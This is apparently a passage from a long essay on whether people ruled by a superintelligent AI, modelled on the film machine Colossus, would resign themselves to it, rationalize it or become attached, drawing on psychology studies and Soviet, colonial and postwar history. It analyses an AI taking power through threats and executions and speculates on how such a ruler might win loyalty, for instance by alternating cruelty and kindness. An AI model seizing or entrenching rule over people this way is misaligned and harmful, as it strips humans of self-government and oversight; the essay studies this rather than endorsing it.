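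A superintelligence that kept improving would not necessarily keep inspiring awe, even though it would always exceed people's understanding, because people could not see most of the improvement. Gwen cannot follow the explanation of her father's drug, so one a thousand times deeper would look much the same to her. She would notice only new effects, such as another cure. Children born under the AI might not be amazed even by those, because they would have no earlier idea of the world for the AI to overturn. They could defer to it in everything while feeling no more awe than people now feel at electric light.

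## Coming to accept what cannot be changed

People who gained nothing from an AI's rule, and neither feared it nor felt awe of it, might still leave it in charge because they saw no way to remove it. This is resignation, which means giving up on an outcome because nothing one does seems likely to bring it about.

The AI company employee who spoke to Teslo did not prefer AI rule but sounded resigned to it. He said matter-of-factly that once superintelligence existed, he could not "see any other option for where humanity will go". Because he helps to build the technology, his belief that nobody can stop it makes that a little more likely to be true.

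In the condition for supporting an AI ruler, V > pA + (1 − p)F − C, resignation means that p is close to zero. When p is exactly zero, A drops out and the condition becomes V > F − C. Gwen Tully could then believe that a restored parliament would give her a perfect life, worth 100, and still stay home, because she would be comparing her present life only with life after a failed revolt. This explains her behavior, but she might still hate the AI. Psychologists have studied whether losing hope of A also changes people's feelings, leading them to rate V higher or A lower.

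### The belief that AI is inevitable

Some people already sound resigned to AI. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) sorted attitudes in online discussions of medical AI into exploratory, cautious, skeptical and resigned. Resigned contributors thought the technology would spread whatever they did. They wrote more about adapting to it than about reducing its risks.

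Legislators can think this way too. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzed US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which people from the industry often described the development of AI as unavoidable. They argued that laws to limit its spread were therefore neither possible nor desirable. Senator Richard Blumenthal came to treat a pause as unfeasible, but he also proposed requiring AI developers to get a license. A legislature that expects limits to fail will not pass any, which lowers p.

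Expecting a technology does not make everyone accept it. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), most Americans believed someone would develop superhuman AI, yet 30% thought nobody ever should.

### Reactance and rationalization

The American psychologist Jack Brehm argued in 1966 that people who lose a freedom, or think they are about to, feel an urge to get it back, which he called reactance. The forbidden option also becomes more attractive. In an early experiment, Brehm and colleagues let participants choose a record as a gift but told some of them that a particular one was unavailable. Those participants rated that record much more highly.

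Other research has found the opposite, that people talk themselves into liking what they are stuck with. This is rationalization, as when the fox in Aesop's fable decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that the response depends on how final the loss seems. They noticed that experiments on rationalization mostly used events that had already happened or definitely would, while experiments on reactance left people a way around the restriction, as when Brehm's participants could still buy the record.

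To test this, they told 76 students that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. The rest read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. The students then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them. The table gives standardized regression coefficients for the effect of each version compared with reading nothing more. A positive number means a more favorable attitude to the limits.

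| What students read about the law | All students | Frequent drivers |
|---|---|---|
| It will definitely take effect | +0.26 | +0.41 |
| It will probably take effect | −0.18 | −0.40 |

The −0.18 narrowly missed statistical significance. Students who rarely drove showed neither effect, which suggests that people rationalize or resist only when they have something to lose.

Students who read that the law was certain might instead have assumed that nobody opposed it and that it was therefore a good law. The researchers designed their next experiment, with 258 American adults, to rule this out. Participants read about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. When the ban was described as certain, those who read about the United States cared less about using a phone at the wheel than those who read about India. When it was described as only likely, those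 who read about the United States cared more. Whether officials had a reasonable chance of voting the ban down or only a small one made no clear difference.

If that result is right, even slim hope is enough to keep people resentful. But the groups were small, with about 25 students in each for the speed-limit study and 32 adults in the other, and everyone was reacting to a few paragraphs about an imaginary law. Laurin and colleagues also doubted that people would rationalize every restriction, however final. They thought some might be too sudden or abhorrent, such as a government announcement that the state would arrange all marriages from now on.

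Acceptance may depend on more than whether a restriction is final. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people reacted favorably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when they noticed it but had little mental capacity to spare.

### People who cannot leave

Citizens of a worldwide AI government would have nowhere to emigrate to. Laurin, Steven Shepherd and Kay studied a mild form of this situation in *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo* (2010). The Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System* describes one of their three experiments, in which 28 Canadian women read that leaving Canada would become either easier or harder in the next few years. They then read about gender inequality in Canada, including a claim that men's starting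 salaries were 20% higher than women's. The women who had read that leaving would get harder were less likely to blame the inequality on a fault in Canada's system.

The women were excusing an injustice that affected them personally and was unrelated to the emigration rules. The researchers found a similar effect when students felt stuck at their university. If AI rule worked the same way, people who felt trapped under it might start to defend its decisions about schools or hospitals as well as its hold on power.

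However, an experiment with about 14 people in each group can reliably detect only a very large effect, and small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. Most Canadians also have no wish to leave their country. East Germans could not legally leave for the West after 1961, and many risked their lives to get out.

### Before and after a change takes effect

Laurin's later paper, *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), reports three field studies of what happens when a real change that people have been expecting takes effect. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* gives the number of participants in each study.

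- San Francisco banned the sale of plastic water bottles in 2014. Laurin surveyed 29 residents just before the ban began and 50 in the following week. The later group viewed it more favorably.
- Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios in 2015. Smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did in such places, and then estimated it again either two days before the ban (127 people) or two days after (121). Those who answered after the ban lowered their estimates, as if to convince themselves that they had not lost much.
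- Donald Trump became president in January 2017. Laurin surveyed 621 Americans in early December, in mid-January and in the three days after the inauguration. After it, they were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive about him as more negative.

The shift toward Trump also appeared among people who had wanted another candidate, those who disliked his performance at the inauguration, and those who said they had learned nothing new about him. Laurin suggests that once a situation feels real, people feel less able to change it and adjust their own response instead. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, she also concludes that polls about a proposal overestimate how much opposition will remain once it takes effect. On that view, the share of Americans who reject a world run by superintelligence, 59% in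 Blue Rose's polling, would shrink soon after such a world began.

It might not shrink by much. For every two people who warmed to Trump, about one cooled toward him. Laurin measured the change within days, and the studies do not show how long it lasted. New policies also don't always become popular as soon as they take effect. *Pacific Standard* cites Obamacare as one that did, but its main parts took effect in 2014, and polls by the health research group KFF found more Americans against it than for it until 2017, when Republicans in Congress were trying to repeal it.

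The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* predicted that New York drivers would come to view a fee for entering the city center more favorably. In Stockholm, about a third of residents supported a similar charge before a trial in 2006, just over half voted to keep it that September, and around 70% supported it by 2011. But the charge also cut traffic by about a fifth, so many drivers may have changed their minds because they spent less time in jams. If an AI governed well, it would be just as hard to tell whether people who came to accept its rule were rationalizing or had honestly reassessed it.

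The best evidence against quick rationalization comes from reactions to Trump's second victory. Stavrova and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectories of Psychological Outcomes During the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, surveyed 623 Americans up to seven times, from three weeks before the election to a month after the inauguration. People who had voted for Kamala Harris or a minor candidate lost trust in American institutions when the result came in, and kept losing it. By the last survey, their trust was 0.78 standard deviations below where it had started, a large drop, and their optimism was 0.43 standard deviations lower. Their sadness, fear and anger had subsided within a month of the election but were rising again by February.

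The two sets of results do not strictly conflict, because Laurin asked about Trump himself, and Stavrova and colleagues asked about democracy, the government and the media. Opinions of Trump could improve slightly during a long decline in trust in the other three. Hope of winning the next election does little to explain why the losers of 2024 stayed unhappy, since the losers of 2016 could hope for that too and still warmed to Trump. The four months of growing distrust seem a better guide to how people respond when a government they oppose starts changing things they care about.

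### System justification and its critics

In 1994 the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed system justification theory, which holds that people have a general motive to defend the social order they live in, as well as themselves and their group. Caricati and Owuamalam (2020) explain in *System Justification Among the Disadvantaged* that this motive is supposed to serve psychological needs, because believing the existing order is fair makes the world seem more predictable and less threatening and lets people share an outlook with those around them.

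All three motives lead people at the top to defend the order. People at the bottom are conflicted, because defending the order means defending their own disadvantage. The theory's boldest claim is that they often defend it anyway, because it is easier to change a belief than a society. Cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding clashing beliefs, should be worst for those who suffer most, so they should sometimes defend the order even more strongly than the people who benefit from it. If this were true, the people whom an AI treated worst could become some of its strongest supporters.

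Large surveys do not support this. *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?* (Brandt, 2013) analyzed answers from 151,794 people in three long-running surveys, two American and one worldwide. On average, low-status people did not see their society as more legitimate than high-status people did. The difference was mostly close to zero or in the opposite direction, and neither a country's inequality nor its civil liberties affected it in the way the theory would suggest. *Subjective Status and Perceived Legitimacy Across Countries* (Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues, 2020) used new data from 12,788 people in 30 countries and found that people who placed themselves higher in society saw it as more legitimate. The study tested eight factors that might have reversed this pattern, and none did.

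Part of the experimental evidence has weakened too. A 2005 study reported that when people's social system is threatened, they seek to justify the system through how they judge victims of misfortune. Two Japanese experiments published in 2026 found no sign of the predicted effects, according to FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*.

These results count against the claim that the worst-off defend the social order most. They are consistent with the weaker claim that some disadvantaged people defend it, which nobody in the debate denies, but researchers disagree about why these people do so. Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears argued in *Addressing Evidential and Theoretical Inconsistencies in System-Justification Theory* (2018) that ordinary loyalty to one's own groups can explain it without a special motive. Later papers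 in this line of work describe several ways this can happen.

One possibility is that people are simply describing their society accurately. Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues (2023), in *A social identity model of system attitudes (SIMSA)*, give the example of secretaries who know that the board of directors earns more than they do and always will. The secretaries can acknowledge this, and even think it fair, without wanting to defend it, whereas Jost's theory describes people who are actively biased in favor of the order. A survey question about whether society is fair can easily fail to distinguish the two attitudes, but the difference would matter to a ruler in trouble, because people who only acknowledge its position would not come to its aid.

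People may also support a social order because they hope to rise in it, or because they identify with the whole country more than with their own group. Others may support it because some people rank below them. In a study that Caricati and Owuamalam cite, nurses were more inclined to justify the hierarchy of their profession when they could compare themselves with lower-ranked healthcare assistants.

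The evidence does not entirely favor the critics. *Across borders and time* (Valdes, 2025) found that data from 42 countries mostly fitted explanations based on people's own interests and those of their groups. But after New Zealand's 2023 election, disadvantaged people on the losing side who kept defending the system seemed to do so more because they felt it was under threat than because they were optimistic about the future, which is closer to Jost's account.

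AI rule would remove some of these reasons for support. Every human would rank below the AI, and none could hope to be promoted to its level. People might still compare themselves favorably with their ancestors, or with other humans if the AI gave some people more than others. They could also acknowledge that the AI governs better than any parliament, as the secretaries acknowledge the board's salaries. That would be enough for people to live quietly under AI rule, but it falls well short of the fervor that Colossus expects.

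### AI rule that looks permanent

If people resist what seems uncertain and rationalize what seems final, resentment of an AI should be strongest while the outcome is still open. Opponents of a handover would resent it most during the campaign before the vote. Colossus gives its speech only after defeating the attempts at sabotage, when, according to Laurin's theory, people would start looking for the good side of its rule.

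The same theory suggests an awkward choice for anyone who designs an AI government. People with a small but real chance of removing the AI have more freedom than people with none, but they may complain about it more because they still have hope. A visitor who judged the two societies by how contented people seemed could easily prefer the one where the AI can't be removed.

People may not expect to come to accept what they cannot change. In *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert let photography students keep one of two prints they had made. Students whose choice was final liked their print more than students who had several days to swap it. Other students did not expect this to matter, and most wanted the option to swap. People might likewise be less willing to vote for a permanent handover than a reversible one, but find it easier to live with afterwards. The comparison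 is weaker for people who voted against the handover, because the students had chosen their own print.

Gradual dependence might provoke the least reactance, because no single event draws attention to the loss of control. By the time people notice the loss, it may already look irreversible. Children born under the AI would have even less to react against, since reactance is a response to losing a freedom and they would never have had this one.

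A regime can also stop looking permanent. Laurin and colleagues suggested that this helped to spread the Arab uprisings of 2011. Citizens make excuses for a dictatorship while it seems fixed, but when a similar one falls in a neighboring country, they start to resent their own. An AI that ruled the whole world would have no neighboring regime whose fall could make its own rule seem less permanent. It would still have to avoid visible failures, because a week of blackouts might persuade millions of people that it was not invincible.

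### From a bottle ban to the loss of self-government

Making peace with AI rule would mean giving up much more than making peace with San Francisco's bottle ban. A San Franciscan has to think only slightly less of bottled water, while someone under AI rule would have to think less of voting, of arguing about laws that might change, and of raising children who could one day run the country. People are also reminded of a large loss more often. Ontario's smokers could tell themselves that they had hardly ever smoked on patios, but people would find it harder to persuade themselves that they had never cared who governed them, although those who seldom voted might manage it.

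The scale of the loss could also make people more accepting. In the speed-limit experiment, when the law was certain to take effect, the people it affected most rationalized it most. AI rule would affect everyone and would be more final than anything Laurin studied, so people could be more strongly motivated to see it favorably. No experiment can settle this, because researchers cannot permanently take away people's self-government to see how they adjust.

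Soviet rule in Lithuania is a partial test. The Soviet Union annexed the country in 1940 and, apart from three years of German occupation, ruled it for half a century. Armed resistance had ended by the mid-1950s, and open opposition was rare for the next three decades. Yet in a referendum in February 1991, when most voters had no adult memory of independence, more than 90% of those who took part voted for it. If Lithuanians had been rationalizing Soviet rule, they stopped when they got their first good chance to end it. But Soviet rule never offered them the wealth that a superintelligence might, and families and churches had preserved a national identity older than the occupation. People ruled by an AI would be remembering self-government in general, which may be a weaker reason to resist than loyalty to a nation.

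The Lithuanian case also shows a problem with the test for acceptance, which requires that resistance be safe and have a fair chance of success. Suppose Gwen has sincerely come to think well of the AI because she was stuck with it. Under the test's conditions she is no longer stuck, so the reason for her good opinion disappears. She might join the opposition within weeks and be puzzled that she ever felt differently. The test would then classify her as having only complied, even though her praise of the AI at staff meetings was sincere.

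## The argument that coerced people would not become attached to their ruler

If Gwen's good opinion of the AI disappears as soon as she can safely act against it, she was never attached to it. Attachment would keep her loyal after the threats and her father's drug were gone. Forbin's "Never!" implies that nobody in her position would become attached to the AI, but he gives no reasons. His argument is probably as follows.

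1. The ruler secures obedience by threatening people.
2. People become attached only to someone in whom they see goodwill.
3. They must also be free to withhold their affection.
4. Threats destroy both the appearance of goodwill and that freedom.
5. Therefore people ruled by threat may obey the ruler, and even marvel at it, but they will not love it.

The Florentine official Niccolò Machiavelli accepted part of this argument in *The Prince*, written around 1513. He argued that a wise prince relies on fear, because a prince controls whether people fear him but not whether they love him. He also thought that fear went well with admiration. In his example, Hannibal's cruelty and courage made his soldiers revere him and kept a very mixed army from quarrelling in a foreign country. But Machiavelli thought a prince should want both love and fear, and that they were only difficult to combine, whereas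 the argument above makes the stronger claim that no ruler can have both.

### Whether the threats last

Colossus threatens people openly. Pynadath, in *Evil AI @ The Movies*, chooses "We can co-exist, but only on my terms" as the machine's characteristic line. An AI that came to power because people handed it control or gradually came to depend on it might never threaten anyone, so the argument would not apply to it. Even Colossus could stop making threats once its position was secure.

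A defender of the argument can reply that a threat can still coerce people without being repeated. Gwen would know that the AI could resume the executions at any time, whatever it had promised. But she might think about this less each year, and her grandchildren might not think about it at all.

Every government makes threats, which is also a problem for the argument. A Dane who persistently evades tax can go to prison, yet many Danes love their country. They can vote to change the tax, though, and most of them think it pays for something worthwhile. Machiavelli held that subjects can fear a prince without hating him, provided he executes people only for a clear reason and leaves everyone's property alone. The argument is therefore more plausible if it covers only threats that people cannot control and do not think are for their own good.

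### Goodwill

The English philosopher P. F. Strawson gave the best-known account of why goodwill matters in his essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). If a man treads on someone's hand, it may hurt just as much whether he slipped while trying to help or did it out of contempt, but the contempt causes a resentment that the accident does not. Segal (2025) explains in *Gratitude for What We Are Owed* that people tend to feel the opposite response, gratitude, when others benefit them out of goodwill. Gwen has a reason to be grateful to the AI for making her father's drug if she believes it cares whether he lives. She has much less reason if she believes it makes the drug only to keep her turning up for work, even though the benefit is the same.

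One objection is that people love many things that have no will. Fishermen love the sea even though it drowns some of them, and they don't resent it, because it doesn't do so on purpose. If people came to think of the AI as a force of nature, they might love it even though it was deadly. Thinking of it this way would also help to explain why domination by a machine might hurt people's pride less than domination by a person.

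Strawson thought that when people stop treating someone as responsible for their actions, they can still fear or pity that person, but they give up gratitude along with resentment, and also the kind of love that adults sometimes feel for each other. People who saw the AI the way they see the weather might forgive it everything, but love it only as they love the sea. It would be hard to see Colossus that way, since it makes speeches about its intentions and kills people for disobeying. The claim about goodwill holds up well for a ruler like that, but it requires only that people believe they see goodwill, and they can be wrong about that.

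### Freedom

The claim that people must be free to withhold affection is weaker. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre wrote that a lover "does not desire to possess the beloved as one possesses a thing". The lover wants to be loved freely, but also wants the other person not to be free to stop. Sartre thought this contradiction made love hopeless. Holmes and Daniel, in *The Lover-Beloved Relation Reconsidered*, think he was too gloomy, because someone can see another person as an object of desire and still be aware that they are free, much as a reader absorbed in a novel is aware that its author created it freely.

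Sartre's account of what lovers want explains why Colossus might find forced love unsatisfying, but it does not show that the machine's subjects could not feel such love. Small children love parents they did not choose and cannot leave, and many love parents who hit them. Leonard Rosenblum and Harry Harlow reported in 1963 that infant monkeys clung to a cloth "mother" even when it blasted them with compressed air. Attachment evidently does not always require freedom, though adults, unlike infants, have other people to turn to.

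The claim is partly right. Threats work by changing what people choose to do, and people cannot simply choose to love. If a ruler threatened to kill everyone who did not love it, many people would declare their love whether or not they felt it. The seventeenth-century French philosopher Blaise Pascal advised people who wanted religious faith to behave as if they had it, by taking holy water and having masses said, until they believed. Frightened subjects could try to learn to love their ruler in the same way, and they would have more reason to try if the AI could tell real feelings from acted ones. But Pascal was advising people who wanted to believe. Frightened subjects would find it harder, because they would have to forget that they were practicing out of fear, and every new execution would remind them.

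If threats prevent love, it is probably mainly because they show ill will. Abusive relationships are a hard test of this, because the victim has often seen the abuser's ill will up close for years.

### Love for an abuser

The Canadian psychologists Donald Dutton and Susan Painter proposed in 1981 that abuse can strengthen a victim's attachment to the abuser. In their theory, traumatic bonding requires intermittent abuse and a marked imbalance of power. When the abuse stops, the victim feels relief and receives comfort from the abuser. This is one of several theories, none of which is widely accepted, according to *Contemporary Review of Empirical and Clinical Studies of Trauma Bonding*.

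To test it, Dutton and Painter (1993) interviewed 75 women who had recently left abusive partners, 50 of whom had suffered physical violence, and assessed them again six months later. *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships* reports that the women's attachment to their former partners had fallen by only about 27% by then. The total amount of abuse, how intermittent it was and the difference in power between the partners together accounted for 55% of the variation in how attached the women still were.

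Dutton and Painter's study of women who had left abusers is good evidence that attachment can outlast threats, but weaker evidence that threats create it. The study did not compare them with women who had left kind partners, who often miss their former partners for months too. Many of the abused women had presumably fallen in love before the abuse began. According to the encyclopedia article *Traumatic Bonding*, nobody has studied lasting affection for an abuser rigorously enough to produce definitive findings.

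A newer study shows that the bond can form without captivity. *The Invisible Abuser* (Lesiak and Gelsthorpe, 2025) reports interviews with 18 women in Britain who had loved partners who repeatedly abused them. All the women were financially independent, and many had lived apart from their partner. In most cases he had left them, and they wanted him back. They described partners who were charming and attentive and then suddenly cruel. One woman could not recall any really happy moments from twelve years of marriage to a man who did not abuse her, but could name a hundred from the abusive relationship. Another said that when she pulled away, her partner gave her everything she wanted.

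Lesiak and Gelsthorpe conclude that abusers deliberately create this attachment to control women. They interviewed only the women, so they cannot establish what the men intended, and they had selected women who stayed only for love. But the women did see goodwill in these men, who comforted them and confided in them about painful childhoods. Their accounts therefore support the claim that attachment depends on the appearance of goodwill, but count against the claim that threats and cruelty destroy that appearance.

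Observers can also mistake a survival tactic for devotion. One woman in the British study *Understanding Resistance Among Survivors of Domestic Violence and Abuse* kept silent because she knew it calmed her partner's anger, while she gradually planned her escape. Another kept wearing a top she hated because her partner liked it.

### Stockholm syndrome

In August 1973, a robber named Jan-Erik Olsson held four people hostage in a Stockholm bank for six days. After their release, the hostages defended their captors and refused to testify against them. Affection toward a captor is now popularly called "Stockholm syndrome", and people often cite it as proof that anyone can learn to love a tyrant.

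The evidence for Stockholm syndrome is thin. When Namnyak and colleagues reviewed the research in 2008, only 12 papers met their criteria, and most of those described individual cases. Nobody had validated a way to diagnose the syndrome. The reviewers found four features common to five famous cases, but journalists choose which kidnappings to publicize and may favor ones that fit the syndrome. An expert quoted in the BBC's *What is Stockholm syndrome?* would be "hard pressed to say that it exists", and neither of the two main psychiatric manuals lists it.

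Stockholm syndrome also seems to be uncommon. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe cite an estimate from the late 1990s that 8% of more than 1,200 hostage and barricade cases in an FBI database showed any sign of it. Many sieges end within hours, so the figure may understate what years of captivity would do. But some apparent cases may not involve any strange attachment, because a hostage can reasonably side with a gunman against a police assault without being fond of him. Kristin Enmark, one of the Stockholm hostages, told the Swedish prime minister by telephone that she was afraid the police would attack and get them killed.

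### Whether a distant ruler could produce the same bond

Abusive partners and bank robbers are physically close to their victims. Wikipedia's *Stockholm syndrome* quotes an interview in which Olsson complained that living with the hostages day after day had made them hard to kill: "There was nothing to do but get to know each other." A dictator and his subjects never get to know each other this way.

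A distant ruler could still meet two of the usual conditions for Stockholm syndrome, but those two cannot be enough to produce attachment. *Does the Stockholm Syndrome affect female sex workers?* lists among the conditions a believable threat to the victim's life and some kindness from the captor, which can include anything that helps the victim survive. Colossus would meet both by killing rebels and feeding everyone else. But most prisons also combine force with regular meals, and few prisoners become attached to the warden.

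Some distant and brutal rulers have inspired grief. After Stalin died in March 1953, people died in the crush of mourners in Moscow. The historian Orlando Figes describes in *The Whisperers* (2007) how even some victims of Stalin's terror wept. Some people fake their grief. In *Nothing to Envy* (2009), the journalist Barbara Demick tells of a North Korean student who felt nothing when Kim Il-sung died in 1994, but made himself cry because everyone around him was crying and his future depended on it. Still, it is hard to believe that all of Stalin's mourners were pretending.

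Many Soviet citizens believed that Stalin meant well. They often blamed the arrests on officials who they thought were deceiving him, and some of those arrested wrote to him for help. If an AI saw everything and enforced its own orders, its subjects would have no officials to blame, so they would find it harder to admire the AI without holding it responsible for killing their neighbors.

An AI could make up for this by being much closer to people than any dictator. It could talk to Gwen every evening, remember her father's birthday and comfort her after a bad shift. But traumatic bonding would also require it to be unpredictable. An AI that punished only disobedience, and always by the same small amount, would be easier to live with than an abusive husband, and people would be less likely to become attached to it in the same way. It could alternate cruelty and kindness on purpose, but it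 would then lose the predictable deterrence that lets it rule with little effort.

### Ukraine after Stalin's famine

Whole populations are a better guide to how people feel about a ruler than couples or hostages are, especially when the ruler's power to punish rises and falls. The most useful case is Ukraine, where Stalin's government responded to a poor harvest in 1932 by punishing villages that missed their grain quotas. Officials went from house to house confiscating food, banned the villages from buying more, and kept people from leaving to look for food elsewhere. More than three million people died.

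Rozenas and Zhukov (2019) traced the politics of 386 Ukrainian districts over the next eight decades in *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty*. Officials might have been harshest where people already opposed Moscow, which would make it hard to tell what the famine itself had done, so the researchers used differences in the weather. Districts with unusually bad weather in 1931 and 1932 had smaller harvests, so the state punished them more harshly and more people starved, for reasons that had nothing to do with their politics.

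The table shows the estimated effect of doubling a district's famine death rate, in standard deviations. A positive number means more opposition to Moscow.

| Years | Behavior | Could Moscow punish it? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941–44 | Giving little support to Soviet partisans | Mostly not | +0.77 |
| 1946–58 | Voting against the only candidate in Soviet elections | Yes | −0.45 |
| 1987–91 | Protesting against Soviet rule | Inconsistently | +0.45 |
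| 2002–14 | Voting against pro-Russian parties and candidates | Hardly | +0.36 |
| 2009–13 | Protesting under the pro-Russian president Viktor Yanukovych | Hardly | +0.50 |

The districts that had suffered most obeyed Moscow the most while it could punish them and rebelled the most when it could not. Early in the German occupation, Soviet partisans met the most opposition in these districts. After the Red Army won at Stalingrad and Kursk in 1943, people could see that the Soviet secret police would soon be back, and by 1944 the partisans were meeting less opposition there than elsewhere.

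Anyone who visited only while Moscow was strong could have wrongly concluded that Ukrainian villagers had come to support the regime. Shortly after the famine, one traveler was stunned to find them apparently more supportive of it. Survivors declared, "We will do everything expected of us", but this is only a promise to comply.

Other explanations can account for some rows of the table, but not easily for all five. Changes in the districts' ethnic makeup could explain the pattern only if they had reversed several times. German propaganda could have turned survivors against the partisans, but Red Army soldiers from the same districts, whom it could not reach, also seem to have deserted or surrendered more often. In western Ukraine, which joined the Soviet Union only in 1939 and escaped the famine, bad weather during the famine years did not predict later politics in the same way.

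The effect also appears among individuals. In a 2017 survey of eastern Ukraine, people who had lost relatives in the famine were 0.34 points more opposed to pro-Russian armed groups, on a five-point scale, than other people were. The difference disappeared in towns that the separatists had held for 90 days, where people had recent reason to be careful.

These results compare districts that suffered more with districts that suffered less, so they do not measure how many people in either loved Stalin. His government was also taking people's food, whereas Colossus kills thousands and then promises plenty. The results from Ukraine show that terror adds nothing to loyalty once it ends, but they may not show how terror followed by decades of generosity would affect loyalty.

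Studies of other kinds of Soviet repression have mostly found similar results. Stalin's security services deported more than 250,000 people from western Ukraine while suppressing a nationalist revolt, and *The Political Legacy of Violence* (Schutte 2017) reports that the communities hit hardest are now less likely to vote for pro-Russian parties. Inside Russia, *Stalin's terror and the long-term political effects of mass repression* links heavier repression to lower turnout in elections from 2003 to 2012. People there seem to have withdrawn from politics, so they are easy to govern but hardly devoted to their rulers.

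In *Fighting for Tyranny*, Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov (2023) found behavior closer to devotion in over 100 million Soviet military records from the Second World War. Soldiers from places with more repression before the war were more likely to fight to the death and less likely to shirk. This seems to conflict with the desertions from famine districts, although that estimate was imprecise, and starvation may affect people differently from arrests. But the soldiers from repressed places also won fewer medals for personal bravery. Fear apparently made them follow orders but do little more, which falls short of the fervor that Colossus expects.

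### Three generations of Crimean Tatars

In May 1944 the Soviet government accused the Crimean Tatars of collaborating with Germany and deported them all, more than 190,000 people by its own count. Most went to Uzbekistan. Many died of hunger and disease, and most of the survivors and their children could not return for over forty years.

Noam Lupu and Leonid Peisakhin surveyed three generations of Crimean Tatar families in 2014 for *The Legacy of Political Violence across Generations* (2017). Starvation and disease had killed deportees more or less indiscriminately, so they could compare families that had suffered more with those that had suffered less. Descendants of those who suffered more identified more strongly with the Crimean Tatars and were more hostile to Russia, even if they were born decades later. Lupu concludes that "generations with no firsthand experience of violence may still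 feel wronged".

Russia had annexed Crimea that same year, which must have made the old grievance feel current. The Crimean Tatars also had a language, a religion and a lost homeland to hold them together in exile. Victims of an AI might have less in common, especially if it chose its targets for military reasons. Colossus kills most of the people in the Soviet town it destroys, and the technicians it executes had nothing in common except their work.

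### Foreign rulers who won acceptance

Foreign rule is the nearest human equivalent of rule by a machine, since in both cases the ruler is not one of the people it governs. Horne, Ben-Nun Bloom and colleagues observe in *The Legitimacy of Alien Rulers* (2016) that people today generally see foreign rulers as illegitimate. The American sociologist Michael Hechter argues in *Legitimating Alien Rule* and his book *Alien Rule* (2013) that such rulers can overcome this if they govern effectively and fairly. Governing effectively means delivering a growing economy and plenty of the public services people want, and governing fairly means following the principles of procedural justice.

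One of his cases is medieval Genoa, where the leading families were close to civil war. From the 1190s the city hired a *podestà*, an outsider with his own soldiers, to govern it for a year at a time. The Genoese trusted him because he belonged to none of their families. Colossus argues similarly that a machine would be a more bearable master than other humans. But the Genoese invited the *podestà*, paid him, and audited his conduct at the end of his year.

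Japan's colonies are a closer parallel to Colossus, because nobody in them had asked for Japanese rule. Hechter and two colleagues compared Taiwan, which Japan took in 1895, with Korea, which it annexed in 1910. Resistance was strongest in the early years, and weaker where local elites had more opportunities and the government was fairer. Taiwan had both advantages and resisted less than Korea.

Hechter's theory also explains the famine districts, because a government that starves people is neither effective nor fair. Hechter (2021) has since written about alien rule and famine in Ireland and Ukraine. But his evidence concerns legitimacy and resistance, which bear on acceptance rather than attachment. A Taiwanese merchant who thought the Japanese courts were honest had a reason not to resist the colonial government, but no particular reason to grieve when it left.

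### Japan and West Germany after 1945

The occupations after the Second World War are the most encouraging precedents for Colossus. American bombers had burned most of Japan's large cities and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs. General Douglas MacArthur, who then governed the country, rarely left the route between his residence and his office, and met few Japanese. Yet ordinary people sent him hundreds of thousands of letters, many of them admiring, and when President Truman dismissed him in April 1951, huge crowds lined the road to the airport.

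The affection did not last. A few weeks later, MacArthur told the US Senate that by the standards of modern civilization the Japanese were like "a boy of twelve". He meant it as a reason to be hopeful about them, but according to John Dower's history of the occupation, *Embracing Defeat* (1999), they felt humiliated, and plans for a memorial to him came to nothing. Their feelings changed because they had discovered how he saw them, not because of any change in threats, which he was no longer in a position to make. The claim about goodwill predicts this, and the episode also shows that people can feel something like love for a distant conqueror while they believe he thinks well of them.

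Self-government returned early in both countries. The Japanese cabinet and civil service kept working under MacArthur's orders, voters elected a parliament in April 1946, and the country regained sovereignty in 1952. West Germans held local elections from 1946, adopted a constitution in 1949 and became almost fully sovereign in 1955. The occupiers said from the start that they would leave, so cooperating with them did not mean accepting their rule forever.

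Two comparisons suggest that this mattered a great deal. The United States kept Okinawa, in the far south of Japan, under its own administration until 1972 and took farmland there for bases. In December 1970, after an American driver hit a pedestrian, thousands of residents of the town of Koza rioted and burned dozens of American cars. In eastern Germany, the Soviet Union installed a communist government that voters could not remove, and workers rose against it in 1953. Both comparisons are imperfect, because Okinawa also had far more American soldiers, and East Germans were poorer than West Germans and had suffered more from their occupiers.

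West Germans were slow to value the new order, even though they had their own government. In 1951 the Allensbach Institute asked them when in the twentieth century Germany had been best off. About two-fifths chose the Nazi years before the war, and only 2% chose the present. By 1963 more than 60% chose the present. Their economy had boomed in the meantime, and they feared the Soviet Union, so elections do not fully explain the change. But West Germans had come to value a state they ran themselves. If they felt any gratitude to the Americans, it was partly because the Americans had given power back, which an AI could not do and remain their ruler.

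### People born under the ruler

Someone born thirty years after Colossus's speech would never have heard it as a threat. She would know the penalties for sabotage as part of the law, like the penalties for burglary. The argument is much weaker in her case, because she would have no reason to see the penalties as a sign of ill will unless somebody taught her to.

Ukrainians and Crimean Tatars passed on the memory of what they had suffered. Only about a fifth of respondents in the Ukrainian survey said they had lost relatives in the famine, yet people in hard-hit districts were more anti-Russian whether or not their own relatives had died. Rozenas and Zhukov infer that families, neighbors, friends and colleagues all pass on the memory. It survived even though the Soviet Union forbade discussion of the famine for half a century.

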